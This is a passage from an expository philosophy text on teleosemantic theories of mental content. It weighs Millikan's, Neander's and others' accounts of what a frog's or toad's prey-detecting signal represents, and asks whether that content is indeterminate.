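The stunned cricket is awkward for Millikan. Her theory implies that the damaged toad's signal is true, although the toad would have signalled in the same way for many things that weren't food. She can say that the signal is true by luck. Neander has less to explain here, because on her theory the signal is a mistake caused by a fault in the toad's brain.

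The experiments don't settle the dispute by themselves, because they show what makes the cells fire, which Millikan thinks is a different question from what the firing stands for. They also leave Neander's answer a little vague. Toads turn towards small squares, and more eagerly towards bars as the bars get longer, so there is no sharp line between worm-like shapes and other shapes. If the signal is correct only when the object is worm-like, it is unclear how long a bar has to be to count.

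### Is there enough room for mistakes?

Neander's theory makes it harder for a frog's signal to be wrong, but still allows for error. Under her theory, brain-damaged frogs that snap at an experimenter's hand have false signals, because a hand isn't small. Early writers on the frog tended to assume that its signal must stand for flies or food, because they thought it could never be wrong otherwise.

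It would still be strange if only damaged animals could make mistakes. People with good eyes see a grey patch as coloured when it has a strongly coloured surround, and any theory of perception should count this as an error. Neander's theory does, because the signal stands for a colour that the patch doesn't have.

Healthy toads seem to make errors of this sort too. A toad's eyes don't move in its head, so when the toad turns, the image of a stationary object slides across its retina. If the object is black against a plain white background, the toad may try to catch it. On Neander's theory the signal is false because the object isn't moving, whereas it would be true if it stood for the image on the retina, which did move. Condition 2 therefore allows a healthy animal to be wrong about the world, though not about whether a pellet is food.

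### Thoughts about tomorrow

You can think about tomorrow even though it hasn't happened yet and so can't have caused your thought. Millikan and others have raised this objection to theories that tie content to causes. If thoughts could only be about things the thinker's brain could respond to, nobody could think about the future.

Neander offers her theory only for the signals that the senses produce, not for thoughts like this one, so the example doesn't refute it. But it does show that she has a lot left to explain. If perceptual signals stand only for things that can cause them, our ideas of tomorrow, nutrition and hidden properties in general must get their contents in some other way. They may be built out of simpler ideas, but nobody has shown in detail how this would work.

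Millikan's theory is more ambitious, since it is meant to cover bee dances, human thoughts and sentences. It can also begin to explain thoughts about the future more easily. If you put a coat by the door because you think it will rain tomorrow, doing so helps only if it does rain, and the rain doesn't have to cause the thought. That is an advantage in a general theory of content, but it does little to show that the frog's signal stands for food.

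### Does anyone studying toads need functions?

In *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, Frances Egan (2022) writes that Neander's treatment of the toad should "close the books" on the dispute among teleosemanticists, because "prey" and "toad food" don't match what the cells respond to. But Egan disagrees with Neander about why this matters, and doubts that functions or contents help explain how toads recognise prey.

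Egan thinks that teleosemanticists have the order of explanation backwards. To explain how the animal recognises prey, scientists have to find the cells responsible and say precisely what makes them fire. They can do both without knowing what selection favoured the cells for, but nobody can work out what the cells are for until both are done. On her view, saying that the cells represent something worm-like is just a convenient way to describe what they respond to.

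Teleosemanticists could accept much of this. People needn't discover facts in the order in which those facts depend on one another, as Harvey's discovery about the heart showed. Neander also wants to explain what makes a signal mistaken, and listing the signal's causes doesn't explain that. For example, a full list of what makes the cells fire in Ewert's brain-damaged toads would include bars that move sideways. If we say that healthy toads show what the cells are supposed to respond to, we are relying on a standard, and Neander explains where that standard comes from.

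Egan offers another standard. Suppose a machine adds numbers, and we label its physical states with the numbers they stand for. If it goes from the states labelled 57 and 43 to the one labelled 100, it has added correctly. If it ends in the state labelled 99, it has made a mistake, and if it ends in a state with no label, it has malfunctioned. We can say all this without knowing the machine's history. Egan thinks theories of vision and navigation work the same way. One such theory is that a desert ant finds its nest by calculating the direction and distance home from wherever it has wandered, and this explanation doesn't mention the ant's ancestors.

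This works well when there is only one sensible way to label the states. But whether Fresco and colleagues' circuit computes "or" or "and" depends on how we group its voltages. Something has to determine which grouping sets the standard, which suggests that the labels aren't enough on their own. It might be the circuit's current use rather than its history, so this isn't an argument for selection in particular.

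Neander had already criticised the view that content is only a useful gloss, in a paper that grew out of a comment on one of Egan's talks, though she didn't claim to reproduce Egan's position exactly. People who hold this view say that the right gloss depends on what a scientist is trying to explain. But trying to explain vision, rather than how geese fly, is itself a state of mind with content. Neander argues that if no content is real, the scientist's aims can't have any, and if the aims do have content, people who hold the view are assuming what needed explaining.

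She allows that someone could treat content as a gloss when describing brain cells but as real when describing whole people. This would be consistent, although it would leave human thought unexplained. Her argument would then have little force for the toad, because a scientist with real aims can use a gloss to describe an animal's brain.

### Do Millikan and Neander disagree?

When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its eye has done what it was selected to do, but its tongue hasn't caught food. Millikan and Neander could both accept this description. They differ over whether to call the signal false, which might seem to be only a disagreement about a word.

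The two answers are useful for different purposes, and neither can replace the other. To explain why a toad turned towards a strip of card, we should mention the card's shape and movement, because the toad would have ignored the same strip moving sideways. We should mention food if we want to explain why toads still turn towards such things.

But Neander and Millikan are each offering a theory of what content really is, not just a convenient way of speaking. The difference between their theories also matters more for people than for frogs. Suppose you see a wax apple in a bowl and take it for a real one. You correctly perceive it as round and red, but you falsely believe that you could eat it. You can be both right and wrong because your perception and your belief have different contents. Neander's theory gives a sensible account of the perception, and Millikan's does the same for the belief,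 if it can be made precise enough.

In the usual story, the frog has only one signal, which both registers what is in front of it and triggers its tongue strike. If the frog had a separate state that combined what it saw with, for example, how earlier catches had tasted, we could let the visual signal stand for something small, dark and moving and let the other state stand for food. Without such a state, Neander's and Millikan's theories assign these two contents, respectively, to the same signal, and the frog's evolutionary history gives some support to each.

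## Can stricter rules of explanation single out one function?

Agar's "small, dark, moving food" combines Millikan's answer and Neander's instead of choosing between them, so a signal is correct only if it is correct on both. If we treat toads the same way, the healthy toad that turns towards a strip of card and the brain-damaged toad that responds to a cricket moving sideways are both mistaken.

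It is hard to know where the list of properties should stop. Artiga applies the same reasoning to the dragonfly neurons that fire when a small target crosses the dragonfly's view. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons would stand for something like a black, small, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. The reasoning gives a single answer, but he thinks it is clearly a bad one.

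He relies on Martínez's distinction between two problems. A theory has an *indeterminacy problem* if it allows several contents where there should be only one, and an *adequacy problem* if it gives a content that is plainly wrong. Neander's extreme example was a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday". That theory would have an adequacy problem but no indeterminacy problem.

Adequacy is hard to judge, since people don't agree about what frogs and dragonflies represent. Artiga admits that the long description of the mosquito is less bizarre than "today is Tuesday", and that some people might call it a borderline case. A rule can also pass the test by producing the word we would have used anyway. So we should ask whether we have any reason to accept a rule apart from its results.

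### One correct function for every trait

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carolyn Price argues in *Determinate functions* (1998) and *Functions in Mind* (2001) that every trait has a single correct function, and she sets out principles for finding it. She intends these principles to apply to functions in general, and the book presents the argument as part of a theory of functions before turning to the mind.

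To settle the frog's case, such principles must determine which effect in the chain from launching the tongue to feeding the frog is the function. They must also determine how to describe that effect, since a frog that catches a fly also catches an insect, and whether the detector is for responding to flies or to images of flies. Principles that did all this would remove all four kinds of indeterminacy.

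Price holds that the kimu climb their hill to avoid predators, not to see red. This suggests she would say the frog snaps at food, since food similarly makes better sense of the snap than small dark things do. That is a reason to choose one content over another, but it doesn't show that the snap has only one function.

Berent Enç replied in 2002, agreeing that teleological theories of content can succeed only if functions are determinate but raising problems for Price's attempt to show that they are. Winning also cites him for several arguments that the facts of selection don't pick out one function. If Enç was right that these theories need determinate functions and that selection doesn't determine them, all the theories in this family fail, including Price's.

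The premise that Price and Enç share seems too strong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that these theories appeal to more than functions. On Neander's theory, for example, the frog's eye doesn't represent food because it doesn't respond to nutrients. This holds even if nobody can say whether the tongue is for catching flies or for getting food.

Martínez doubts that any theory of functions could give a single answer for detectors, as Price wants, and also give the right answers for hearts, beaks and wings. Neander's lowest-level rule shows how hard this is, since it works well for the heart but implies that a zebra's stripes are for reflecting light in a pattern. Still, an advantage of Price's approach is that her principles could be tested on other organs. If they worked for hearts and beaks, we would have a reason to trust them about frogs.

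### What keeps the properties together?

Martínez accepts that a detector can have indefinitely many functions, so the mechanism in his imaginary creature Democritus has the functions of indicating peaches, indicating orange round things and indicating food. He looks instead for a single content by asking why these properties regularly occur together.

He borrows an idea from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who suggested that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. These are groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Most orange round things near Democritus are nutritious because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. The recipe for finding the content goes roughly like this:

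1. Start with some properties that help explain why selection favoured the detector. They should include one that the animal can detect, such as being orange and round, and one that is useful to it, such as being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that has kept these properties together. Here it is the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps together with them, such as having a certain kind of DNA.

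The result is the natural kind *peach*, so the signal stands for a peach. Any of the relevant properties should give this result as a starting point, because they all lead to the same mechanism. If an experimenter shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the signal is false. Similarly, if frogs ate only flies, their signal would stand for a fly, and a frog that snapped at a pellet would be mistaken.

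On Boyd's account, a cluster counts as a kind partly because it is useful to some field of study, as the kind *acid* is to chemistry. But a theory meant to explain where content comes from can't depend on what chemists are trying to do. Martínez therefore changes the account to require only that the clustering help explain why selection favoured the detector.

Martínez also has to say which mechanism to choose, because large mechanisms contain smaller ones. If the whole earth were a single self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis claims, it would keep peaches orange and nutritious, but it would also keep a core of iron and nickel deep beneath them. Democritus's signal would then stand for something absurd. To avoid this, Martínez chooses the mechanism whose cluster of properties is contained in the cluster of every other candidate. He allows that in some cases there may be no such mechanism.

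This rule may not give the answer he wants. Flies have all the features that insects share, plus some of their own, such as a single pair of wings, so the cluster for insects is smaller than the cluster for flies. If shared ancestry counts as a mechanism that keeps insects nutritious and mobile, the frog's signal should stand for an insect. If it doesn't count, it is unclear what the rule implies for real toads, because they eat beetles, woodlice and worms as well as flies, and these animals don't share a single process of reproduction.

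Artiga objects that the recipe doesn't exclude patterns of light. The pattern of light striking a dragonfly's eye also helps explain why selection favoured the dragonfly's detector, so it seems to belong among the properties in step 1. But mosquito reproduction, which explains why small flying things are nutritious, doesn't explain why they cast images on a dragonfly's retina. We would need a wider mechanism to explain both, and English may have no word for the resulting cluster.

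He also asks how the recipe could work for a property like being red. Red things may have little in common except their colour, and a single property needs no mechanism to hold it together. If every content must be a cluster, it is hard to see how an animal could represent red. If only some are, we need another theory for the rest.

Martínez argues that his recipe gives a genuine kind of content because saying what a signal stands for is a compressed way of explaining why the signal exists. "Peach" does this well, because peaches explain how a mechanism that responds to orange round things fed Democritus's ancestors. This gives the recipe some support that doesn't depend on our intuitions about peaches. But he grants that simpler theories, including the one that leaves Democritus's signal indeterminate, fit the same principle. The principle therefore can't show that "peach" is better than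 "food".

At best, the recipe removes the indeterminacy that comes from properties that occur together. It doesn't clearly fix the level of generality or exclude the nearer links in a chain of causes, and it isn't meant for choosing among a trait's effects.

### The property that explains the others

Artiga keeps Martínez's question about why the properties go together, but he doesn't require the answer to be a natural kind. He also adopts Millikan's appeal to the consumer of the signal, which excludes light and images. In his final definition, a signal R represents a set of properties S if:

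1. There is a producer whose function is to make certain signals when certain states of affairs obtain, and a consumer whose function is to act in certain ways when the producer makes those signals.
2. The least detailed Normal explanation of how such consumers have performed their function must mention a set of properties P, and the properties in P tend to occur together.
3. S is the subset of P (in symbols, S ⊆ P) that best explains why, in Normal conditions, the properties in P tend to occur together.

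"Normal" has Millikan's sense here. Artiga adds that if two properties explain the others equally well, S contains both. If S is the whole of P, condition 3 excludes nothing and the content is P. He offers the definition only as a sufficient condition, because beliefs and desires may need a different treatment.

By "explains", Artiga means a relation that holds in the world whether or not anyone is interested in it. In northern New England, for example, the presence of a predatory crab explains why a certain snail tends to have a thicker shell. One way to find the best explanation is to count how many other properties each property helps explain. Cystic fibrosis tends to occur together with inflamed lungs and, in men, infertility. The pairs in which one of these explains another are

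T = {(cystic fibrosis, inflammation), (cystic fibrosis, infertility)}

Cystic fibrosis comes first in both pairs, so it is the best explanation of why the three occur together.

For the dragonfly, suppose that P contains being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious, being free of poison and being able to fly. Being a mosquito explains the other four properties. Being small doesn't explain being nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain being able to fly. Artiga points out that no mechanism leads from wings to the production of an insect, although wings help explain why there are mosquitoes, since they helped mosquitoes survive. The neurons therefore stand for a mosquito. By the same reasoning, the signal of a frog that ate only flies would stand for a fly.

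The definition also handles some cases that trouble Martínez. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests. Water helps them because it is liquid, evaporates and cools things down, and its being H₂O explains all three. So a bee's signal stands for water, which is also what biologists say bees collect. If an animal's success depended only on something's being red, P would contain just that property and the signal would stand for red.

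Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why an insect is nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, and neither explains the other. Artiga concludes that the signal stands for a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper, and so on, and that "bug" is a good enough approximation. But the list and "bug" aren't always interchangeable. Suppose a new kind of midge arrives at the pond, and a dragonfly catches one and gets a good meal. Its signal is true if it stands for a bug, but false if it stands only for the insects on the list.

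A more serious difficulty is that "mosquito" may not belong in P at all. Condition 2 admits only what the least detailed explanation *must* mention. Ancestral dragonflies would have done just as well eating anything else that was equally small, nutritious and harmless, as frogs would have done eating beetles. If the explanation can leave out mosquitoes, P contains only the other properties. None of these explains the rest, so they are all equally bad explanations and the content seems to be the whole of P. That is more or less Agar's answer, which Artiga wanted to avoid. Artiga could allow more detailed explanations in condition 2, but he relies on the least detailed one to exclude gravity and other background conditions.

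Condition 1 also takes the consumer's function for granted. Artiga says that the dragonfly's motor system is for steering the dragonfly and catching a mosquito to digest later. If the system were only for getting the dragonfly to its target, it would succeed whether or not the target was nutritious, and "nutritious" would drop out of P. So we have to choose a link in the chain of effects before we can apply the rule. The rule does exclude the nearer causes of the signal, thanks to Millikan. It would also deal with properties that occur together and with levels of generality if we could be sure that "mosquito" belonged in P.

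Artiga anticipates the charge that his rule is ad hoc. He replies that theories of content already rely on explanatory relations between signals and the world, so it is natural to use one more. He also thinks the contents his rule picks out help explain behaviour. Toads respond to moving dark shapes, catch small objects and digest what flies contain, and we can make sense of all this by saying that their signal means "fly". This is a good reason to mention flies somewhere in the explanation, but a toad that ignores a motionless fly is easier to understand if the signal stands for something that moves.

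His remaining reason is that the rule's answers agree with science and common sense. "Fly" may match the way we talk about toads, but it isn't obvious that the science supports it. According to a review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Neander can reach "small, dark and moving" without her own theory of content, by asking which contents suit an explanation of how the toad's visual system processes information. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* similarly argues that theories that base content on benefits to the animal conflict with the contents that animal behaviour scientists have independent reasons to accept.

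### Standards inside the organism

Winning is suspicious of any theory that relies on us to pick the right description. The philosopher Michael Bishop complained that people who define justified belief in terms of reliable processes can choose whichever description of the process gives the verdict they want. Winning thinks people who define functions in terms of selection can do the same.

Winning looks for something that could fix the level of description without our help. To tell houses from other buildings, you have to notice some details and ignore others, such as whether there are four windows or five. He argues that sorting things this way doesn't require a mind. An enzyme binds to molecules of a certain type, and small differences in the shapes of those molecules don't affect the reaction that follows. The enzyme therefore sorts molecules in a definite way, regardless of what biologists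 find interesting.

To show how such sorting could set a standard, Winning imagines an automated factory. Some robots assemble and carry components, while others patrol the factory and check their work. When an inspector finds a robot doing its job badly, it takes that robot offline to be repaired or scrapped. On Winning's view, a worker's function is to do whatever the inspectors enforce. The standard would still be the factory's own even if an outsider thought it was silly.

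Cells have a similar system for protein folding. A protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and other proteins act as sensors that respond when too many are unfolded or misfolded. The cell may then make more of the molecules that help proteins fold, or make new proteins more slowly. If conditions are bad enough, the sensors can cause the cell to destroy itself. Under Winning's rule, a part's proper function consists of the activities that such systems enforce.

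This rule has better independent support than the others, at least for the parts of cells. Biologists discovered these control systems independently of the problem about frogs, and the systems do distinguish working parts from faulty ones. They might also settle how far along a chain of effects a function extends. If a sensor responds to misfolded proteins but not to their later effects, then it enforces only folding.

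It is less clear that the rule works for whole organs. Part of the brain adjusts the heart rate, but Winning accepts that no single system detects and corrects heart failure. He argues that many small monitors can together enforce a larger standard. If one device checks for a 1 and another checks for a 5 in the next position, the pair checks for the sequence 1, 5. Similarly, the monitors in the heart's cells could together enforce pumping, though he admits that nobody can yet describe how.

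The standards for individual cells might add up to a standard for healthy tissue but not to one for pumping. Some babies, for example, are born with a hole between two chambers of the heart. Each cell around the hole may be healthy, and its monitors may have nothing to correct, while the heart pumps some of the blood the wrong way.

Monitors can go wrong as well. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. If a part is malfunctioning whenever the body's own controls act against it, those cells must have been malfunctioning, yet the fault seems to lie with the immune system. Winning could say that the immune system is failing by another monitor's standard, but he would then need to explain why that standard takes priority.

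For the mice and the silent hawks, Winning says only that there will be some definite standard for hearing, which may not match any of our descriptions. Presumably nothing inside a mouse registers that its ears have missed a silent hawk, so the rule seems to imply that the ears aren't malfunctioning. That is the right result, but it doesn't depend on selection, since on this view an organism that came together by accident would have functions as soon as its monitors started working. Winning has given up the selected-effects account, so he hasn't told us what selection favoured the mouse's hearing for.

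Winning also considers the objection that his rule moves the frog's problem to the monitors. A sensor might respond to a build-up of certain harmful molecules, which is also a sign that part of the cell's energy supply has failed, and one could describe what it detects either way. He replies that this is a problem of translation. A frog has a single category for the things it snaps at, and it cannot distinguish flies from food or from small dark moving things. There may be no fact about which English phrase correctly translates that category, but this doesn't make the category itself indeterminate.

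The reply is convincing as an account of how frogs sort things. They treat flies and pellets alike, and we don't need a better English word to say so. But whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on which of the phrases is right, and we can't settle that from how frogs sort things, because they sort pellets with flies.

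## Can we accept that there is no single right answer?

If nothing about the frog settles which English phrase fits its signal, perhaps no phrase is the right one. Several philosophers accept some version of this conclusion, but they disagree about why it is true, which creatures it applies to, and whether the signal has several contents or none.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American drinks machine with a device that checks for US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device isn't perfect, because a metal slug of the right kind also puts it into Q.

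Suppose the device ends up in Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the quarter-balboa is now the coin it should accept, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett thinks that what the device's state stands for when it accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on how the device got to Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will stand for quarter-balboas once people have put the device to use. Taking the device apart would reveal no further fact about what its state stands for.

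Many philosophers would agree that a coin machine's states have only the meaning people give them, but would say that human thoughts are different. Dennett answers with a robot that you build to protect you while you hibernate for four hundred years. It would have to find energy, make plans and bargain with other robots. If its states mean something only because you built it for a purpose, he argues, then ours mean something only because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. Natural selection has no intentions we could consult. Dennett concludes that "there is no fact of the matter" when more than one account of what something is for has good support.

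Dennett thinks some interpretations are wrong. He agrees that selection favoured hearts for circulating blood and not for their rhythm. Another of his examples is a mechanism, present in animals from fish to humans, that responds to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what would have looked like that before there were churches and bridges, and answered that it was another animal facing you. So the mechanism signals to a fish, roughly, that somebody is looking at it, which explains why the fish prepares to flee. If we mention only the symmetry, we miss the mechanism's purpose. But Dennett thinks nothing could settle whether that purpose is to detect only predators or to detect predators, rivals and mates.

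The frog's problem is that a single history fits several descriptions, and the device's move to Panama is not a very good model of it. In Panama the device changes jobs, which the selected-effects account can handle by counting recent selection, as it does for the emu's wings. The device is more like the frog before the move, when it detects quarters in America by detecting discs of a certain weight, size and material. Dennett says that only the intentions of the people who make and use the device then favour the description "quarter". Frogs have no makers, so he relies on the *intentional stance*, the practice of explaining something as if it had beliefs and purposes. Selected-effects theorists can't do the same, because functions would then depend on interpreters. They could still agree that the causal facts don't single out one description.

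### Creatures without beliefs and desires

Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, finds this indeterminacy in frogs but not in people. If you want ice cream and go to the fridge, your action will satisfy your desire only if there is ice cream in the fridge, so that is what you believe. In general, a belief represents the condition in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires behind them. Eating ice cream may also nourish you and even help you to have children, but your desire was for ice cream, so those further effects have no bearing on whether it is satisfied.

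A frog's brain, by contrast, uses separate channels of visual information to guide prey-catching, avoidance of obstacles and escape from threats, and brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities without disrupting the others. The prey signal leads only to a strike. Papineau argued in 1998 that only desires could give behaviour a definite end, but later became less sure. Under Neander's rule, the function of the prey-catching system seems to be catching flies, since the stomach may be at fault if the frog catches a fly but doesn't digest it.

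But the same signal also belongs to the larger system that swallows prey and to the still larger one that digests it. Relative to these three systems, it stands for a fly, for something to fill the stomach, and for a source of nutrients. Papineau sees two ways to respond. We could say that only creatures with beliefs and desires have states with content, in which case the frog's signal has none. Or we could accept that its content varies with the system and always say which system we mean.

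Papineau doesn't set a high standard for having beliefs and desires. An animal could meet it without language or consciousness, through innate responses to combinations of drives and sensory states. But the same information has to be available to serve different desires, so it isn't enough for an animal to stop hunting when it is full, though Papineau once thought it was.

Papineau's indeterminacy concerns only the chain of effects. He thinks "small, dark and moving" is not a candidate for the content, because a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. Neander would disagree, so Papineau's relative contents would not end her dispute with Millikan.

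Mark Rowlands proposed in 1997 that an evolved mechanism has both an *algorithmic* function, which gives a content to the mechanism itself, and an *organismic* function, which gives a content to the whole animal. We might then say that the frog's detector represents something small, dark and moving, while the frog represents food. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the detector represents it correctly but the frog misrepresents it as food. Since the detector and the frog each have their own content, the two functions never conflicted, so the proposal isn't strictly a way of accepting indeterminacy.

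This works well for the dispute between Millikan and Neander, but we still have to decide whether the whole frog represents flies or food, and whether the detector represents an object or an image on the retina. Papineau's three systems also suggest there are more than two levels to choose from.

### Giving up precise content altogether

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, thinks that Fodor found a real problem and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rosenberg's argument goes roughly as follows:

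1. If the mind is physical, content must come from physical causes that don't themselves have content.
2. The content of a brain state depends on its function, and natural selection is the only physical process that can make things look as if they have purposes.
3. Natural selection can't distinguish "fly" from "fly or pellet", or from countless other descriptions.
4. So no state of a brain, whether a frog's or a person's, has exactly one precise content.

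Fodor would have given up step 2. Rosenberg keeps it and accepts the conclusion, writing that "Thought really is much less determinate than language lets on". (His view has also turned up in arguments about AI.)

To support step 3, he says that there is no selection for anything in nature, only selection *against*. The environment removes traits that do badly and lets the rest through, including neutral ones. A harmful gene next to a beneficial one on a chromosome can survive until the chromosome happens to break between them.

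But even selection against can separate causes from by-products. Rosenberg himself says that a blood molecule that bound oxygen badly would be selected against, whereas one that failed to reflect red light would not be. Sober drew the same distinction, and it applies to frogs too. A frog that ignored flies would have starved, and a frog that ignored pellets would have done slightly better than the others. So the history counts against "fly or pellet", whatever we call the process. It doesn't decide between flies, food and small dark moving things, because a frog that ignored any of these would have starved. Rosenberg is right that some indeterminacy remains, but much less than step 3 suggests.

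Rosenberg goes further in a later work, *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), where he denies that there are any beliefs or desires in the brain. Part of his evidence is that neuroscientists can use the firing of a rat's brain cells to tell where it is and predict which path it will take. He thinks these cells play the role we attribute to beliefs without being about anything. A teleosemanticist would describe the same discovery as showing how rats represent places, so it gives his conclusion little support. He also has to answer the old objection that nobody could believe or assert such a view if it were true. In any case, denying that a signal has any content is very different from accepting that it has three equally good ones.

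### Several contents at once

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends the idea that a signal can have several equally good contents. He compares the frog's signal to a vague word such as "bald", which has no sharp boundary but is still usable because it plainly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Saul Kripke raised a much worse problem in the 1980s, that a word's past use might place no limits at all on its future use. Bergman argues that the frog's signal is more like "bald", since it may stand for something small and dark, for a fly or for food, but not for a distant helicopter. If frogs could talk, a call that was indeterminate in this way would still help other frogs catch food.

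The comparison shows at most that the frog's signal could be indeterminate. To show that it is, Bergman develops an argument that Papineau had sketched. Philosophers disagree about what the signal's content is, as well as about which theory gives the right content. Papineau had settled on "flying insect" by 2016. Some philosophers favour "food" because they want a content that makes sense of the frog's behaviour. Others favour "small dark thing" because they want one that matches what the frog can tell apart. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that both sides are right and the signal has several contents.

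Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a question has no single right answer, since people can disagree for centuries about questions that do have one. But here both sides agree about what frogs eat, what makes the signal occur and how the mechanism evolved. It is hard to see what further discovery could settle the matter.

A signal can plausibly have more than one content. Millikan thinks that some signals both describe a situation and direct a response. A beaver's splash, for example, might mean both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. Collier similarly argues that when a theory gives a state several contents, each helps to explain something different.

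Three years later, Bergman set out what such a theory would have to achieve. He calls the set of contents that a theory gives to a signal its *indeterminacy profile*. For the frog, this might be

{there is a speck flitting by, there is an insect flitting by}

The theory should account for the contents that people actually attribute to signals. Those contents should also serve their usual functions of setting a standard of correctness, making sense of behaviour and specifying what a signal indicates. Bergman argues that a profile can do all this. Each content sets its own standard, so a signal can be correct in one respect and mistaken in another, just as a cheque can have the right signature and the wrong date. This answers the worry that it would be contradictory for a signal set off by a pellet to be both correct and mistaken.

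Bergman suggests adding numbers to the profile, using measures from Martínez. In the earlier example, the frog meets 90 flies and 10 pellets. If its signal stands for something small, dark and moving, it is correct every time, and a correct signal brings an average net gain of 8 units. If it stands for a fly, it is correct 90 per cent of the time, and a correct signal brings 9 units. "Small, dark and moving" better describes what the signal indicates, and "fly" better explains why the frog snaps. This would explain why people who study vision tend to prefer the first description and people who study feeding the second.

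Philosophers usually think of truth as all or nothing, which doesn't fit well with a signal that is correct in only some respects. Bergman replies that being correct may not be the same as being true, at least for signals so unlike sentences. Another difficulty is that his basic theory also includes the image on the frog's retina in the profile, which almost nobody wants. He leaves open whether to accept this or find a rule that excludes the image. So even someone who accepts several contents still needs a way to exclude the wrong ones.

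By this time, Bergman had decided that vagueness was probably a different phenomenon. Suppose he says that his mother is tall. We could try giving this sentence a profile of precise contents, such as that she is at least 179.9 centimetres tall, that she is at least 180.0 centimetres tall, and so on. But the profile would need a first and a last member, and "tall" doesn't seem to have sharp limits even of that kind. The frog's signal clearly meets the conditions for each of its contents, whereas it is unclear whether any exact height is the right cut-off for "tall". His case for several contents therefore has to do without the comparison, and it is probably stronger for that. (Winning also thinks that the two differ, but he regards a choice between levels of description as worse than vagueness.)

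### Would it spread to human thought?

If a frog's signal can stand for several things at once, perhaps your belief that there is a fly in the room can too. Most philosophers would count that against a theory, since you seem to know that you are thinking about a fly. Dennett and Rosenberg accept that human thought is indeterminate, while Papineau and Bergman try to keep the indeterminacy from extending to human thought.

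Dennett makes his conclusion more believable with an imaginary tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the glug they have come across is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call it glug. They know no chemistry and have never had any reason to distinguish the two gases, so Dennett says there is no fact about whether they are wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't show that your belief about the fly is indeterminate between flies and small dark specks. You can tell these apart, and you would withdraw your belief if what you took for a fly turned out to be a bit of fluff.

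Bergman uses a similar difference to explain why human beliefs avoid this indeterminacy. He imagines a frog that can learn. It finds pellets unpleasant to swallow and notices that a popping sound comes before them, so it stops signalling when it hears a pop. If its signal stood for small dark things, the frog would now be missing things it used to detect correctly, and learning would have made it worse at its task. It is more natural to say that the signal stood for food or flies all along and that the frog has become better at spotting them. This excludes contents that are too close to the senses. Contents that are too close to reproduction are excluded because a belief has many uses. You might use your belief about the fly to swat it, photograph it or open a window, and the only content that all these plans rely on is that there is a fly.

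This is promising but not conclusive. Peter Schulte pointed out to Bergman that the signal's content might simply change as the frog learns. Martínez raises a different problem, using the example of a belief that there was food inside the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Nobody could have acted successfully on that belief, so it is unclear how past success could give it a definite content. Bergman is optimistic about finding an answer but hasn't yet given one.

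Papineau's solution depends on desires having definite ends, which isn't obvious either. A desire for sex has the function of leading to sex, but also to conception and children. He uses Neander's rule to pick sex as the desire's end, arguing that only a lack of sexual activity would show that the desire itself was malfunctioning. But a person with a healthy desire may not have met anyone. We could add a condition about having a willing partner, but we could equally add conditions about fertility and say that the desire is for having children. The rule had the same weakness when we applied it to hearts.

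### Does medicine need a single function?

Doctors should be able to say whether a heart is diseased even if philosophers haven't decided whether it is for pumping or for circulating blood.

Doctors can accept that there is no single right answer, since both descriptions lead to the same diagnosis for the bleeding patient and for the leaking valve. The descriptions of the frog's snap differ only on whether a healthy frog has made a mistake, which matters for a theory of content but not for a vet. Indeterminacy is therefore less of a problem for medicine than for teleosemantics.

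The gosling that attached itself to a porcupine is a harder case. If there is no fact about whether the mechanism is for attaching the gosling to its mother or to the first large moving object, biology may not settle whether Wakefield is right about the gosling or Fagerberg and Garson are. A doctor whose patient was in a similar position would have to consider something else, such as whether the patient is suffering.

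The lack of a single right answer is unwelcome to people who define disease as malfunction in order to limit what a society can call an illness. But their definition could still rule out "sluggish schizophrenia", because presumably no plausible account of what any part of the brain is for would make political dissent a malfunction.

### The discovery of an electric sense

Dennett moves quickly from saying that two interpretations are well supported to saying that there is no fact about which is right. Keeley (1999), in *Fixing content and function in neurobiological systems*, tests this against the history of biology. A century earlier, nobody had imagined that animals might have an electric sense. By 1999, scientists widely agreed that many bony fish, amphibians, sharks, skates and rays have one. They reached this agreement by combining evidence from animal behaviour, neuroscience and evolutionary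 biology, since no one field would have been enough.

Keeley concludes that claims about function are often uncertain, but that this gives us little reason to think them indeterminate. He argues that Dennett finds indeterminacy because his reasoning about adaptation draws on only one of the relevant fields. Dennett's strong conclusion doesn't follow from the methods biologists actually use, and if he keeps it by keeping his own method, we would learn little from it about biology as biologists practise it.

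This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disagreement today shows there is nothing to find. Suppose two biologists disagree about whether an organ in a shark's skin senses electricity or temperature. Both may have good evidence, but an experiment can show that one is wrong. It is less clear that the reply helps with the frog. Once everyone agrees that the shark senses electric fields, a philosopher can still ask whether the organ is for detecting fields or for detecting the prey that produce them. The agreement Keeley describes doesn't seem to settle that question, and biologists may not need it settled.

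### When indeterminacy does harm

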